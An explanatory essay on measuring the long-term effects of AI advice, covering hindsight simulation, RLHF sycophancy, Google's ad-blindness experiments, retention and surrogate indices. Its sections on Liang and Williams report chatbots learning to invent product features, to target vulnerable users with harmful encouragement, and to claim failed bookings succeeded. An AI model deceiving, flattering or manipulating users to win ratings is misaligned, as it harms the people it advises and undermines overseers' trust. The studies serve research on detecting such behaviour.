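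Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked what they needed. A chatbot that persuaded every customer to buy nothing would have scored higher. Ordinary training also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility for advice on restaurants and courses.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what one of these chatbots had learned from ordinary training. Before this training, Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the desired feature in 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent and 20.9% of cases where the list had no information about it. Afterwards, these rates rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so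 the model still had much of the correct information but reported it less often.

A more accurate preference model wouldn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which a company has unlimited rating data, and traces sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to errors in modelling them. If people's immediate ratings favour a pleasing falsehood, a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will score it highly too. Hindsight simulation shows people the simulated consequences of the advice before they rate it.

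### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to a version of Llama 3 8B with either ordinary or hindsight training. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

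| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found them almost equal. The difference appeared once people knew what they had bought. Similarly, ratings of Claude were low in cases where users regretted acting on its advice.

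For the hindsight-trained chatbot, though, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases. The researchers found no clear link for the other chatbot. They report only the significance levels, but if each test used about 100 people, the correlations would be roughly 0.34 and 0.07. Even the first is modest, because ratings would account for only about 12% of the variation in utility.

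A likely explanation is that an honest chatbot gives people good news only when there is some. Customers are pleased and buy a television when they hear that a suitable one is available, and are disappointed and keep their money when they hear that there isn't one. If a chatbot tells almost everyone that it has what they want, their satisfaction no longer indicates whether it does. Ratings may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model that hasn't been trained to maximise them. This is a reason to keep collecting thumbs-up clicks while giving them little weight in training.

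The study was also limited to ten shopping scenarios with replies generated in advance, and participants didn't spend their own money. People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

### Errors in the world model

Liang and colleagues argue that their method works even if the world model makes mistakes. The chatbot's replies don't affect those mistakes, so training doesn't reward it for distorting the simulated result. This is correct, but training can still reward a chatbot for steering people towards actions that the world model overrates.

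Suppose the simulator estimated a 60% chance that the friend's restaurant would succeed, instead of 40%. By that estimate, the possible $70,000 would be worth $42,000 on average, more than the $40,000 in the bank. Training would then favour the encouraging assistant, even though nothing in the conversation had influenced the simulator. Any estimate above about 57% would have the same effect.

The simulator's errors would partly cancel out over thousands of conversations if they went in different directions for different restaurants, but not if they all went in the same direction. For example, a simulator that had learned about restaurants mainly from profiles of successful owners would overestimate most new restaurants' chances of success, and so would the assistant trained on it.

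In a test with a weaker world model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the training can work with a weaker model in the shop, where the model mostly had to work out whether a product had a feature that was already on a list, but weak evidence for decisions where the result depends on other people's behaviour, the economy or luck.

Liang and colleagues prove that ratings come closer to reflecting a person's whole utility as hindsight covers more time, but they assume that the rater sees what really follows. Their proof bounds the error from ending the hindsight period too early and doesn't cover errors in the simulation.

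An older experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit a simulator's errors without changing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant simulated experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic. It also didn't test Liang's method, because the same simulated user both had the experience and gave the rating.

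### Learning which users are easily won over

Williams and colleagues' best-known result concerns users who differ in how easily a chatbot can please them. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that already had safety training and trained it further on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one test, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to do it. Background details hinted at which kind each user was.

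Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving other users appropriate advice. Average ratings can make this look like progress. As an invented example, suppose sensible advice gets a thumbs up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable users, while encouragement gets one from 90% of vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, encouraging them raises the overall rate from 79.0% to 80.2%, even though the advice they receive is dangerous.

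The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a test where the flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned a subtler tactic, talking users out of travelling, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

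These were small models from 2024, and some of the simulated users were deliberately extreme, so the results can't show how often current assistants behave this way. They still matter for hindsight simulation, which would correct the problem only if the vulnerable users came to see that the advice had harmed them. A user who remained grateful for the encouragement, whether simulated or real, would still reward it. A company would need to score the simulated outcome directly, as Liang and colleagues did with their utility measure, and look separately at easily influenced users.

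### From televisions to careers and marriages

Some of what the chatbot learned from shopping tasks carried over to other subjects. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on shopping, then tested it on TrustLLM, a general benchmark. On questions designed to detect made-up information, its average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after ordinary training. A model that has learned not to invent television features may also be less likely to invent facts about a medicine, but good advice about whether to leave a job also requires judgement.

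In the shop, the researchers had told the customer what to look for, so everyone knew what a good result was. The product manager at Monzo who wanted to do something else had no such set criteria. They might want meaningful work now and discover a year later that they care more about free evenings. A simulator would have to predict both what the new job would be like and how this person would come to feel about it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in their preferences and tolerance of risk, and suggest adding personal user models.

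The median participant finished the whole study, including the hindsight rating, in just under five minutes. The researchers define utility as a sum of how well each later step goes, with each step counting less than the one before. If each step is a month and counts 5% less than the last, a simulation covering M months leaves out up to 0.95^M of the total, which is 95% for one month, 40% for 18 months and 5% for five years.

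A longer simulation captures more of the advice's consequences but gives errors more time to build up. If a simulator that has been right so far has a 90% chance of getting the next month right, it has only a 15% chance of getting 18 months right in a row. Only some errors would change the verdict on the advice. *R-WoM* (2025), a study of AI agents that operate computers, found that language models predicted the next step fairly well but became much worse over long sequences. People's lives are unlikely to be easier to predict than computer programs, which follow fixed rules.

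Liang and colleagues also show a case in which hindsight training failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one, so the customer bought it. Utility was 0.81 instead of 1, but the customer had no reason to complain because the dishwasher had the racks they wanted and they never learned about the cheaper one. The researchers blame this on partial hindsight, in which customers see only the result of their own choice. With oracle hindsight, customers learn about every option.

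Simulation could improve on waiting by providing oracle hindsight, a view of how each choice would turn out. A simulator could show estimates of both paths to the user who turned down the restaurant, or to someone about to accuse their sister over an inheritance. In real life, they would see only the path they chose. However, these cases are hard to simulate because there are few records of what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

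### Simulating longer chains of events

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried to simulate the consequences of advice over months and years. A model listed events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those, with a rough likelihood and severity for each. The model then described how the most affected groups would fare, and the chatbot used this description to revise its reply. The researchers then trained the chatbot to prefer the revised replies.

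On three safety tests, the replies beat those from strong alternative methods more than 70% of the time on average. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the replies left anyone better off. The researchers say their system doesn't properly model uncertainty about how events unfold. Of the errors they found in the simulated chains, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies, which is worrying in a method for predicting consequences.

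The researchers also tested the system on a disguised version of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which an engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine to pass it. The simulation predicted legal investigations and public outcry, and the revised reply advised against the plan. The researchers left out names and dates so that the model couldn't just recall the scandal. But a model trained on news reports would almost certainly recognize it from the request, so the test is poor evidence that the system can foresee something new.

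### What newer simulators learn from

Simulated users have become more realistic since then. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces a simulator whose conversations were both natural and faithful to the user's goal 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one. More than half of the conversations still failed to be both, and simulating the consequences of advice also requires simulating the year after the conversation.

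Most of the data available for training simulators are about conversations and ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that learn from records of real users to talk to an assistant and evaluate it during the conversation. Training on ratings alone gave the best feedback but the least realistic conversations. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses simulated engagement as a reward for recommending things such as books, and describes its simulator as a useful proxy, "not an oracle". Even a perfect simulator of ratings or engagement would have the same faults as those metrics, and a company could use it to optimise for them faster, without waiting for real users.

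Human predictions of long-term benefit are easier to collect. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a study that, like Kumar's, asked raters which advice would help someone more in the longer term. The study also asked which advice the person would most want now. Separating the two questions is sensible, and outside raters may be less swayed by flattery than the person being flattered. But their answers are still predictions, which Liang calls foresight.

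*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, both argue that companies should train models for longer-term well-being. Anderson and colleagues want this to be a mode that users can choose, and they compare three kinds of training signal:

| Signal, from cheapest to most expensive | Why it still needs real outcomes |
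|---|---|
| Scores for features of each reply, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's view | To check that these features lead to better results |
| A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out | To train the model |
| Comparisons of whole series of conversations, by whether they ended in regret or clarity | To make the comparisons |

The second signal resembles Liang's world model, and its predictions would be surrogates. Anderson and colleagues take seriously the objections that follow-up data are noisy and that collecting them could become surveillance. They propose asking volunteers for as little information as possible, days or weeks later, and using the answers first to evaluate models and then to train them. This would be a start, though it would leave out people who don't volunteer and many results that take more than a few weeks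 to appear.

A company could also test a simulator on completed trials before using it to train an assistant. For example, it could give the simulator a description of the Kenyan business owners and their assistant, then check whether it predicts that the weaker businesses would lose money and the stronger ones wouldn't. A recent model may already have learned the Kenyan results because they are public, so a fair test would need a trial with unpublished results.

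## Google's advertising experiments and long-term retention

A company could wait and measure long-term retention with the usage data it already collects, instead of simulating the future. If bad advice eventually drives users away, fewer of them should still be using the assistant after a year or two. Google's experiments with search ads are good evidence that measuring for longer can reverse a conclusion drawn from short-term results. Showing more ads raised revenue immediately, but users gradually learned to ignore them. However, those users saw ads all the time, while someone who asks an assistant once about a friend's restaurant has far less experience to learn from.

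### How Google measured what users had learned

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a page of search results shows two ads, each with a 5% chance of a click, and that each click earns Google $1. The page earns 10 cents per search. Adding a third ad raises that to 15 cents at first. But if the extra ads are poor and make users less inclined to click on any ad, the chance of a click might fall to 3%, and the three ads would then earn only 9 cents. A short A/B test would show a 50% gain in revenue from a change that eventually reduces it by 10%.

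Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, call this learned indifference ads blindness. They couldn't measure it by running the test for months and watching the gap between the groups change, as they explain in a blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). The direct effect of showing more ads changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine, and even small changes can hide the effect of learning. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for these changes statistically.

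They changed the experiment instead:

1. Both groups see the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group sees more ads for about three months.
3. Both groups see the same ads again.

Any difference in the third step must come from what people learned in the second. In the example, both groups would see two ads again, but one group would click on 5% of them and the other on 3%.

This design gives no result until the months of extra ads are over, so the researchers added another group, chosen afresh each day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the usual ads. Both this group and the long-term group saw the extra ads that day, but only the long-term group was used to them. By comparing the two, the researchers could measure learning while the experiment was still running. Across ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled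 off, roughly along exponential curves.

Google tracked cookies, the small files that identify a browser, rather than people. Anyone who deleted their cookies dropped out of the experiment, so the users left after three months might have been unusual. The researchers ran several checks for this. They also found that the quality of the ads predicted how users' behaviour would change, which would be unlikely if the results were only a side effect of tracking cookies. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a Microsoft paper, reports that the method companies use to estimate this kind of learning goes back to Google's.

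An AI company could use the same design by giving a random half of its users a more candid assistant for three months, then giving everyone the same version and comparing how often the two groups come back. Both groups would then be using an equally flattering assistant, so a difference would reflect what people had learned from experience. The company would also have to deal with anything the assistant remembered about each user, which could make it treat the two groups differently. Users of the more flattering version might also have learned to trust it more.

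### What Google changed

Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads in mobile searches by about half over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this cut reduced revenue substantially in the short term and was neutral in the long term, while users had a better experience. Their blog post instead calls the effect on the business positive. Either way, a company that relied on short tests would have kept the ads.

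Users could tell when ads were bad, and their irritation lowered Google's revenue. Google therefore didn't need to measure whether its users were better off.

### When waiting reverses a result

Reversals like this seem to be uncommon. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change that looks good early rarely turns out to be bad, although the size of the effect often shifts. Public examples may make reversals seem more common than they are, because reversals are more interesting than results that hold up. The exceptions listed in the paper often involve quality.

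| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was above the control group's after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group | Activity was higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered after three months and overtook the comparison group's |
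| Bing deliberately made its results less relevant | People worked harder to refine their searches | They came back less often |

The better product won each time, which supports waiting for long-term results. But people can tell within minutes that a video is trash or that a search has failed, and they can judge again the next day. The later results were also measures of use. Facebook's users spent more time there after a year of fewer notifications, which may or may not have been good for them.

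Long-term effects can sometimes be measured within months. The workshop estimated that a change in how social media posts are ranked has half of its eventual effect on daily use after about a month. If the effect builds up exponentially, as it did with Google's ads, a two-week test would capture about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less, and suggest that chatbots may have a similar problem.

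### Whether retention would reward sound advice

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI told users, "Our goals are aligned with yours". Long-term retention can reward good advice, and so support this claim, only if users eventually notice the benefit and credit it to the assistant. Users must also be free to leave an assistant that advises them badly, and the company must wait long enough to see them leave.

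The user who doesn't invest in the friend's restaurant has little to notice. Retention could still fall for an assistant that encourages the investment, because a user who invests $40,000 and loses it certainly notices. This is the best version of the argument, and it doesn't depend on users being grateful for avoiding a loss.

However, the investor may not blame the assistant. By month 18 they can blame the friend who mismanaged the money, the landlord who raised the rent, and perhaps a bad review. They only half remember their one conversation with the assistant, and it mostly told them what they already wanted to believe, so they may remember the investment as entirely their own idea.

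An investor who does blame the assistant may still keep using it. Their employer may have chosen it, or it may have two years of notes about their life that they don't want to explain again. If its rivals flatter people too, switching won't help. The conversation about the restaurant was also only one of hundreds, so a user who relies on the assistant for spreadsheets might sensibly forgive it and stay.

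Then the company has to keep each group on its own version for 18 months. Experiments in the industry typically last three days to three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, though a few platforms have run some for more than a year. In many of the long experiments, the company keeps updating the product, so the final result reflects a series of versions rather than one. Such a result may be fine for judging a general policy of candour, but it won't show which version gave the bad advice.

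Even if users sometimes notice bad advice, correctly blame the assistant and leave, the effect on retention could be tiny. Suppose that 10,000 people ask each assistant about a restaurant like the friend's, and that, as in the earlier example, 2,500 more of them invest after talking to the encouraging one. Of those 2,500, 1,500 lose everything and 1,000 make $30,000. Suppose also that a quarter of both groups hold the assistant responsible, and that this changes whether one in five of them stays. The encouraging assistant then loses 75 disappointed users and keeps 50 happy ones who would otherwise have left, a net loss of 25 users out of 10,000.

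The encouraging assistant's retention is therefore lower by a quarter of a percentage point (25 users in 10,000), although its extra investors have a combined net loss of $30 million. If about 60% of users would stay anyway, the company would need about 600,000 people in each group, all asking the same kind of question, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For most of the 18 months before that, the encouraging assistant would probably have been more popular.

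The argument works much better for advice that people can check quickly and often. Someone who asks for help with code every day will soon learn whether the code runs, just as Google's users learned about ads.

### Leaving because the advice worked, and staying when it didn't

Sound advice can also lower retention. If the person who complained to an assistant at 3 a.m. starts sleeping through the night, they no longer need advice about sleep. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, acknowledges more generally that the "most useful AI interaction might be a short one". The problem should be smaller for general assistants than for a product that deals only with sleep, because users can return to a general assistant about something else.

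People may also stay out of habit or attachment. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want more of a chatbot while liking it less. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* suggests that people can also keep liking a chatbot without any sign of a wider benefit. Participants, who talked to their AI every other day, found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral or challenging ones throughout the trial and felt increasingly understood by it.

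By the end, users of the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as before, so the difference seems to lie in how those interactions felt. They also showed no gain in intellectual humility and felt no better understood by the people around them. Over the three weeks, a company would have seen no sign of users tiring of the flattery.

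The trial scheduled the conversations, so it couldn't show who would have stopped using the AI. In a separate experiment, the researchers let 500 people try all three styles without labels and asked which one they would most want to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective. So some users want candour and recognise it, which is the most encouraging result here for a company that hopes honesty will be good for business. But these were stated preferences after three short conversations.

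There is less evidence on what users do. When OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4o before release, the sycophantic one got more daily return visits. In experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that participants had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity, which would make them slower to blame it if things went wrong. No AI company appears to have published an experiment that changed how candid its assistant was and then counted who was still using it many months later. The available results all favour flattery, but they cover only the short term, when one would expect flattery to do well.

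### Why retention still matters

An assistant can't help someone who has stopped using it. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) includes this constraint in a mathematical model of an AI that must decide, at each step, whether to offer advice. Without help, the user gets all familiar tasks right but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. The model also includes the user's engagement, meaning the chance that they will follow advice when they get it.

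Advice the user didn't need cuts their chance of following the next tip by 30%. Advice that prevents a mistake closes 30% of the gap between their current chance and 100%. Five unnecessary tips in a row would therefore reduce a fully engaged user's chance of following the next one from 100% to about 17%. If the sixth task is unfamiliar, they have a 42% chance of getting it right, compared with 100% if they were still fully engaged.

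In a simulation of 100 steps, users made the right decision 91% of the time with an AI that chose when to give advice, 85% with one that always gave it and 77% with one that never did. The first AI's advantage over the second fell to three percentage points when familiar and unfamiliar tasks alternated at random.

Steyvers and Mayer didn't test the model on people, and they simplified the adviser's task by assuming that the AI's advice is always correct and that users always know what they would have done without it. Engagement therefore rises when the advice has helped and falls when it was redundant. The model thus assumes that users can tell whether advice helped, which is doubtful in the restaurant example. It does represent the role of retention correctly, because the AI is rewarded when the user makes a correct decision and protects their engagement only so that it can help later.

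The same reasoning applies to how an assistant should disagree with people. Suppose a blunt assistant prevents half of its users' bad decisions but loses 30% of its remaining users after each one, while a tactful assistant prevents 35% and loses 5%. (These numbers are also invented.) Over two decisions, the blunt assistant prevents more mistakes per original user, 0.85 against 0.68. Over five, the tactful one prevents more, 1.6 against 1.4. An assistant that approved of everything might lose no users, but it would prevent no mistakes.

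If a more candid version of its product drives people away, a company should therefore worry and look for a better way to give the same advice, but it shouldn't conclude that the advice was wrong.

### Subscriptions and advertising

The value of keeping a user depends on how the company makes money. A company that charges a $20 monthly subscription earns the same from someone who asks one useful question a month as from someone who chats every night, and the nightly user costs more to serve. A company that earns 5 cents in advertising per visit makes 5 cents a month from the first user and $1.50 from the second.

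Advertising rewards frequent visits as well as long-term retention. Anthropic argues against putting ads in Claude because they would create an incentive to optimise for time spent and how often people return. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it sells subscriptions and competes with OpenAI, but the incentive does exist.

Subscriptions have their own faults. A person who solves their problem and cancels costs the company $20 a month, while one who forgets to cancel counts as retained and gets nothing. Renewal dates also delay the evidence, as Sigerson and colleagues point out. Someone who gets terrible advice on day 3 may not cancel until day 30, after a two-week test has ended.

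Google's experience with mobile ads shows that a company funded by advertising can gain from restraint, but Google gained because users had reacted to bad ads by clicking less. If the users of an ad-funded assistant never find out that its advice was bad, they will keep coming back and seeing the ads.

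## Predicting long-term effects from early measurements

Retention takes a year or more to measure and may still not show whether advice helped. A company could instead use early measurements to predict the long-term benefit itself. Economists do this with a method called the surrogate index. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a Californian job-training programme and, from 18 months of data, closely estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years. But the method needs records of how people's lives turned out, which AI companies generally lack, and its predictions could be badly wrong for a flattering assistant.

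### Nine years of employment from 18 months of data

In the 1980s California set up a programme called Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) to help people on welfare find work. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. In Riverside, the programme group had 4,405 people and the control group 1,040. Staff there urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more effort into training. Over nine years, the Riverside programme raised the share of people with a job in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points, according to state unemployment insurance records.

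Athey and colleagues asked how soon someone could have known this. They hid the later Riverside results from their model, as if those years hadn't happened yet, and estimated the effect in three steps:

1. They took 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and fitted a formula that predicts a person's employment over nine years from their first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments, along with their background. They ignored which of these people had been in the programme.
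2. They applied the formula to everyone in Riverside. The predicted employment is each person's surrogate index.
3. They subtracted the control group's average prediction from the programme group's.

The answer was 6.1 points. The table compares the index with a simpler method that assumes the average effect so far will continue for nine years.

| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
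|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 quarters | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 quarters | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| True effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large in the first years and then shrank, so after six quarters the simple method gave almost twice the true figure. The index did better because people's histories in the other counties showed how well an early job predicted later employment. After one quarter, though, its estimate was much too low, probably because many people hadn't yet found the jobs the programme would help them get.

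Someone running the programme at the time wouldn't have known that six quarters was the right point to stop. They could have added one quarter at a time and watched for the estimate to settle, but they would have needed to wait well beyond the sixth to be sure it had.

### What has to be true for the index to work

The method is easier to assess in symbols. W is 1 for people who get the new programme and 0 for everyone else. S stands for the early measurements, or surrogates, Y for the long-term outcome, and X for what researchers knew about each person beforehand. P records whether a person belongs to the new experiment or to the past data. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome, in the past data, of people with the same early measurements and background:

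μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = past data]

In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect is

average of μ(S, X) where W = 1, minus average of μ(S, X) where W = 0

If there is only one surrogate and its relation to the outcome is linear, the predicted long-term effect is the slope of the line multiplied by the effect on the surrogate.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The sign ⊥ means "is unrelated to", and the bar means "among people with the same".

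- Random assignment: W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1) | X, in the experiment. Y(1) and Y(0) are how a person would do with and without the programme, and likewise for S. Who gets the programme must have nothing to do with how they would have fared either way.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, in the experiment. Once researchers know someone's early measurements and background, learning whether they were in the programme tells them nothing more about the long-term outcome. The programme must therefore work entirely through the surrogates.
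- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same early measurements and background must do equally well later, whether they are in the past data or the new experiment.

A company can guarantee random assignment by running an A/B test, but surrogacy is much harder to ensure. For example, smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings by improving social skills that a maths test doesn't measure, so an index that used only test scores would miss part of the benefit.

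Surrogacy can also fail because of a hidden common cause. Suppose cheerful people give assistants higher ratings and also do better in life, and a new version raises everyone's ratings. Among people who gave the same rating, those with the new version will tend to be less cheerful, so they will do worse later even if the new version did them no harm. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for cases where researchers haven't measured such a cause.

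Comparability is doubtful when the past data come from a very different place. A World Bank blog gives the example of researchers running a job-training trial in Guatemala who use Mexican social security records to learn how early employment relates to later employment.

Athey and colleagues could test surrogacy and comparability because they had the later results. Among Riverside residents with the same background and the same first six quarters, nine-year employment was only 0.4 points higher for those in the programme than for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. With one quarter of data the gap was 5.2 points, so surrogacy clearly failed. Comparability did less well. Even with six quarters of data, employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to put down to chance. The estimate probably remained accurate because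 a shortfall that affects the programme and control groups equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

These tests require the later results. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with the early data alone. They also calculated the range of employment effects consistent with six quarters of data when one assumption is dropped. The effect could be anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4 without assuming surrogacy, and from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4 without assuming comparability. Most of the index's precision therefore comes from the assumptions.

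This matters because the index looks very precise. Its standard errors in the GAIN study were about 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of results, because it excludes later variation that early measurements can't predict. Experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe warned that such narrow margins of error don't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of employment data had predicted the long-term results of many job programmes, researchers would have good reason to trust them for the next one. No such library exists for AI advice.

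### How flattery could fool the index

The method could go wrong for an AI assistant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a company's past data, each extra point of user satisfaction goes with 0.3 points of later benefit, because clear and accurate answers tend to both please and help people. An update then raises satisfaction by 0.5 points through flattery. The index predicts a benefit of 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15, but the true effect is −0.10 because flattered users make worse decisions.

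The surrogacy assumption failed because the update changed people's lives by encouraging bad decisions, which satisfaction ratings don't capture. Among equally satisfied users, those with the update end up 0.25 points worse off than those without it. If the past data all come from before the update, comparability fails too, because with the update a given level of satisfaction goes with less benefit than it used to.

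The company assigned users at random and may have done everything else in its A/B test correctly. Adding more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which the long-term effect is opposite in direction to the one predicted from the surrogate.

Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem with advertisements. If past ads were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy the product. A clickbait ad gets many clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index based only on clicks would overrate it. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error.

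A second surrogate could help the AI company in the same way. Suppose the company combines satisfaction and regret measured after a month into an index. Its past data, with both measures considered together, show 0.2 points more benefit for each point of satisfaction and 0.5 points less for each point of regret. If the flattering update raises satisfaction by 0.5 and regret by 0.3, the index predicts a change in benefit of 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. This prediction has the right direction but is only half the true harm, because some users haven't yet discovered their mistake.

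Optimising the index makes the original error worse. Suppose the company uses satisfaction alone and has two possible updates:

| Update | Change in satisfaction | Predicted benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer explanations | +0.2 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| More flattery | +0.5 | +0.15 | −0.10 |

The company would release the flattering update. If it found four more like that, the index would show a total gain of 0.75 while users had lost 0.50. The index was reasonably accurate for updates not designed to raise satisfaction for its own sake. A company that searches for the highest score will keep finding updates whose scores are too high, and one that trains a model on the score will find them faster.

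Sigerson and colleagues give an example of what they call metric gaming. A company might notice that changes that make people more active after 7 days also tend to make them more active after 60 days. If it then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, it will raise activity at 7 days without necessarily affecting activity at 60 days.

### The Netflix test

The best-known check of the method inside a technology company comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-analysed 200 A/B tests of the company's personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 experimental versions. They used the first 14 days of data to predict a result averaged over 63 days, then checked whether the predictions would have led Netflix to the same decisions as the actual 63-day results.

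The index and the full 63-day test led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a clear improvement in the full test, and none was clearly worse than the existing version. The index missed 35% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the full test. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile, because Netflix could make up for the missed versions by running about 53% more tests, each taking less than a quarter of the time.

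The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of versions had no clear effect after 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed with the full test 79% of the time. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no clear effect for about 86.5% of versions, so the two methods could have agreed on at most 92.5% of versions.

A bigger limitation for anyone interested in advice is that Zhang and colleagues' long-term outcome was the 63-day average of a daily metric, which they predicted from the same metric's values in the first 14 days. Those 14 days make up 22% of the average, so the index already included part of what it was predicting. They don't name the metric, but for Netflix it was most likely some measure of viewing. The test is good evidence that early use predicts use several weeks later. An AI company could get a similar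 result with return visits and still not know whether its advice was good.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used past experiments to learn how to combine several early metrics into one. They checked the new metric on 123 earlier tests of changes meant to increase engagement. By the time of writing, Netflix had calculated it for 257 tests.

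The method can also predict further ahead. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. With more than a month of data, the index gave almost the same estimates. Optimising directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing, so it was worthwhile to learn how early measurements related to the later outcome. However, companies automatically record their own revenue but not their users' savings.

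### Choosing surrogates for advice

An AI company would first have to choose a long-term outcome to predict, such as a user's debts or life satisfaction after a year. It would then need early measurements of things that plausibly lead to that outcome. *Position*, the paper by Anderson and colleagues, suggests reduced regret and progress towards goals, and notes that psychologists already have well-tested questionnaires for several such outcomes. The company could also measure whether people followed the advice.

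| Measurement after one month | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user follow the advice? | Advice too vague or too badly put to act on | People may follow bad advice, and flattery may make them more likely to |
| Has the user made progress towards a goal they named beforehand? | Plans that stall early | The goal itself may be a mistake |
| Does the user regret what they did? | Advice that goes wrong quickly | Many users won't yet know, and some never will |

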